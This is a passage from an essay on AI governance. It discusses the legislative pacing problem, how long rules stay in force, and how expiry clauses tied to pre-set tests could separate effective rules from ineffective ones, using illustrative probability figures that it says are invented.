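Fast AI progress may leave more rules on the books while those rules cover less and less of what matters. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technology. Legislatures that are too slow to write new rules will usually be too slow to repeal old ones as well. Forecasts should therefore have short horizons and say whether a rule must still cover the same kinds of models to count as staying. They should also say whether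 a stricter replacement counts, because a disaster would probably lead to tighter rules.

### Features that also protect good rules

Veto points and organised defenders help keep good rules in place as well as bad ones. Seat belt laws, for example, would be less secure if any new majority could easily repeal them. A measure's checklist score is therefore not a reason to adopt or reject it.

A good design feature widens the gap between a measure's chance of staying if it works and its chance of staying if it doesn't. Suppose a plain expiry date lowered the EU marking rule's chance of staying from 86 to 60 per cent if it works and from 80 to 55 per cent if it doesn't. The chance that the rule is ineffective and still in force would fall from 48 to 33 per cent, but the chance that it works and stays would also fall, from 34 to 24 per cent.

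Now suppose that the rule instead expired only if it failed a test set in advance, and that this lowered its chance of staying to 80 per cent if it works and 50 per cent if it doesn't. The chance of having an ineffective rule in force would fall slightly further, to 30 per cent, while the chance of having a working one would fall only to 32 per cent. These numbers are invented. A clause like this would also help forecasters by settling in advance what counts as failure.
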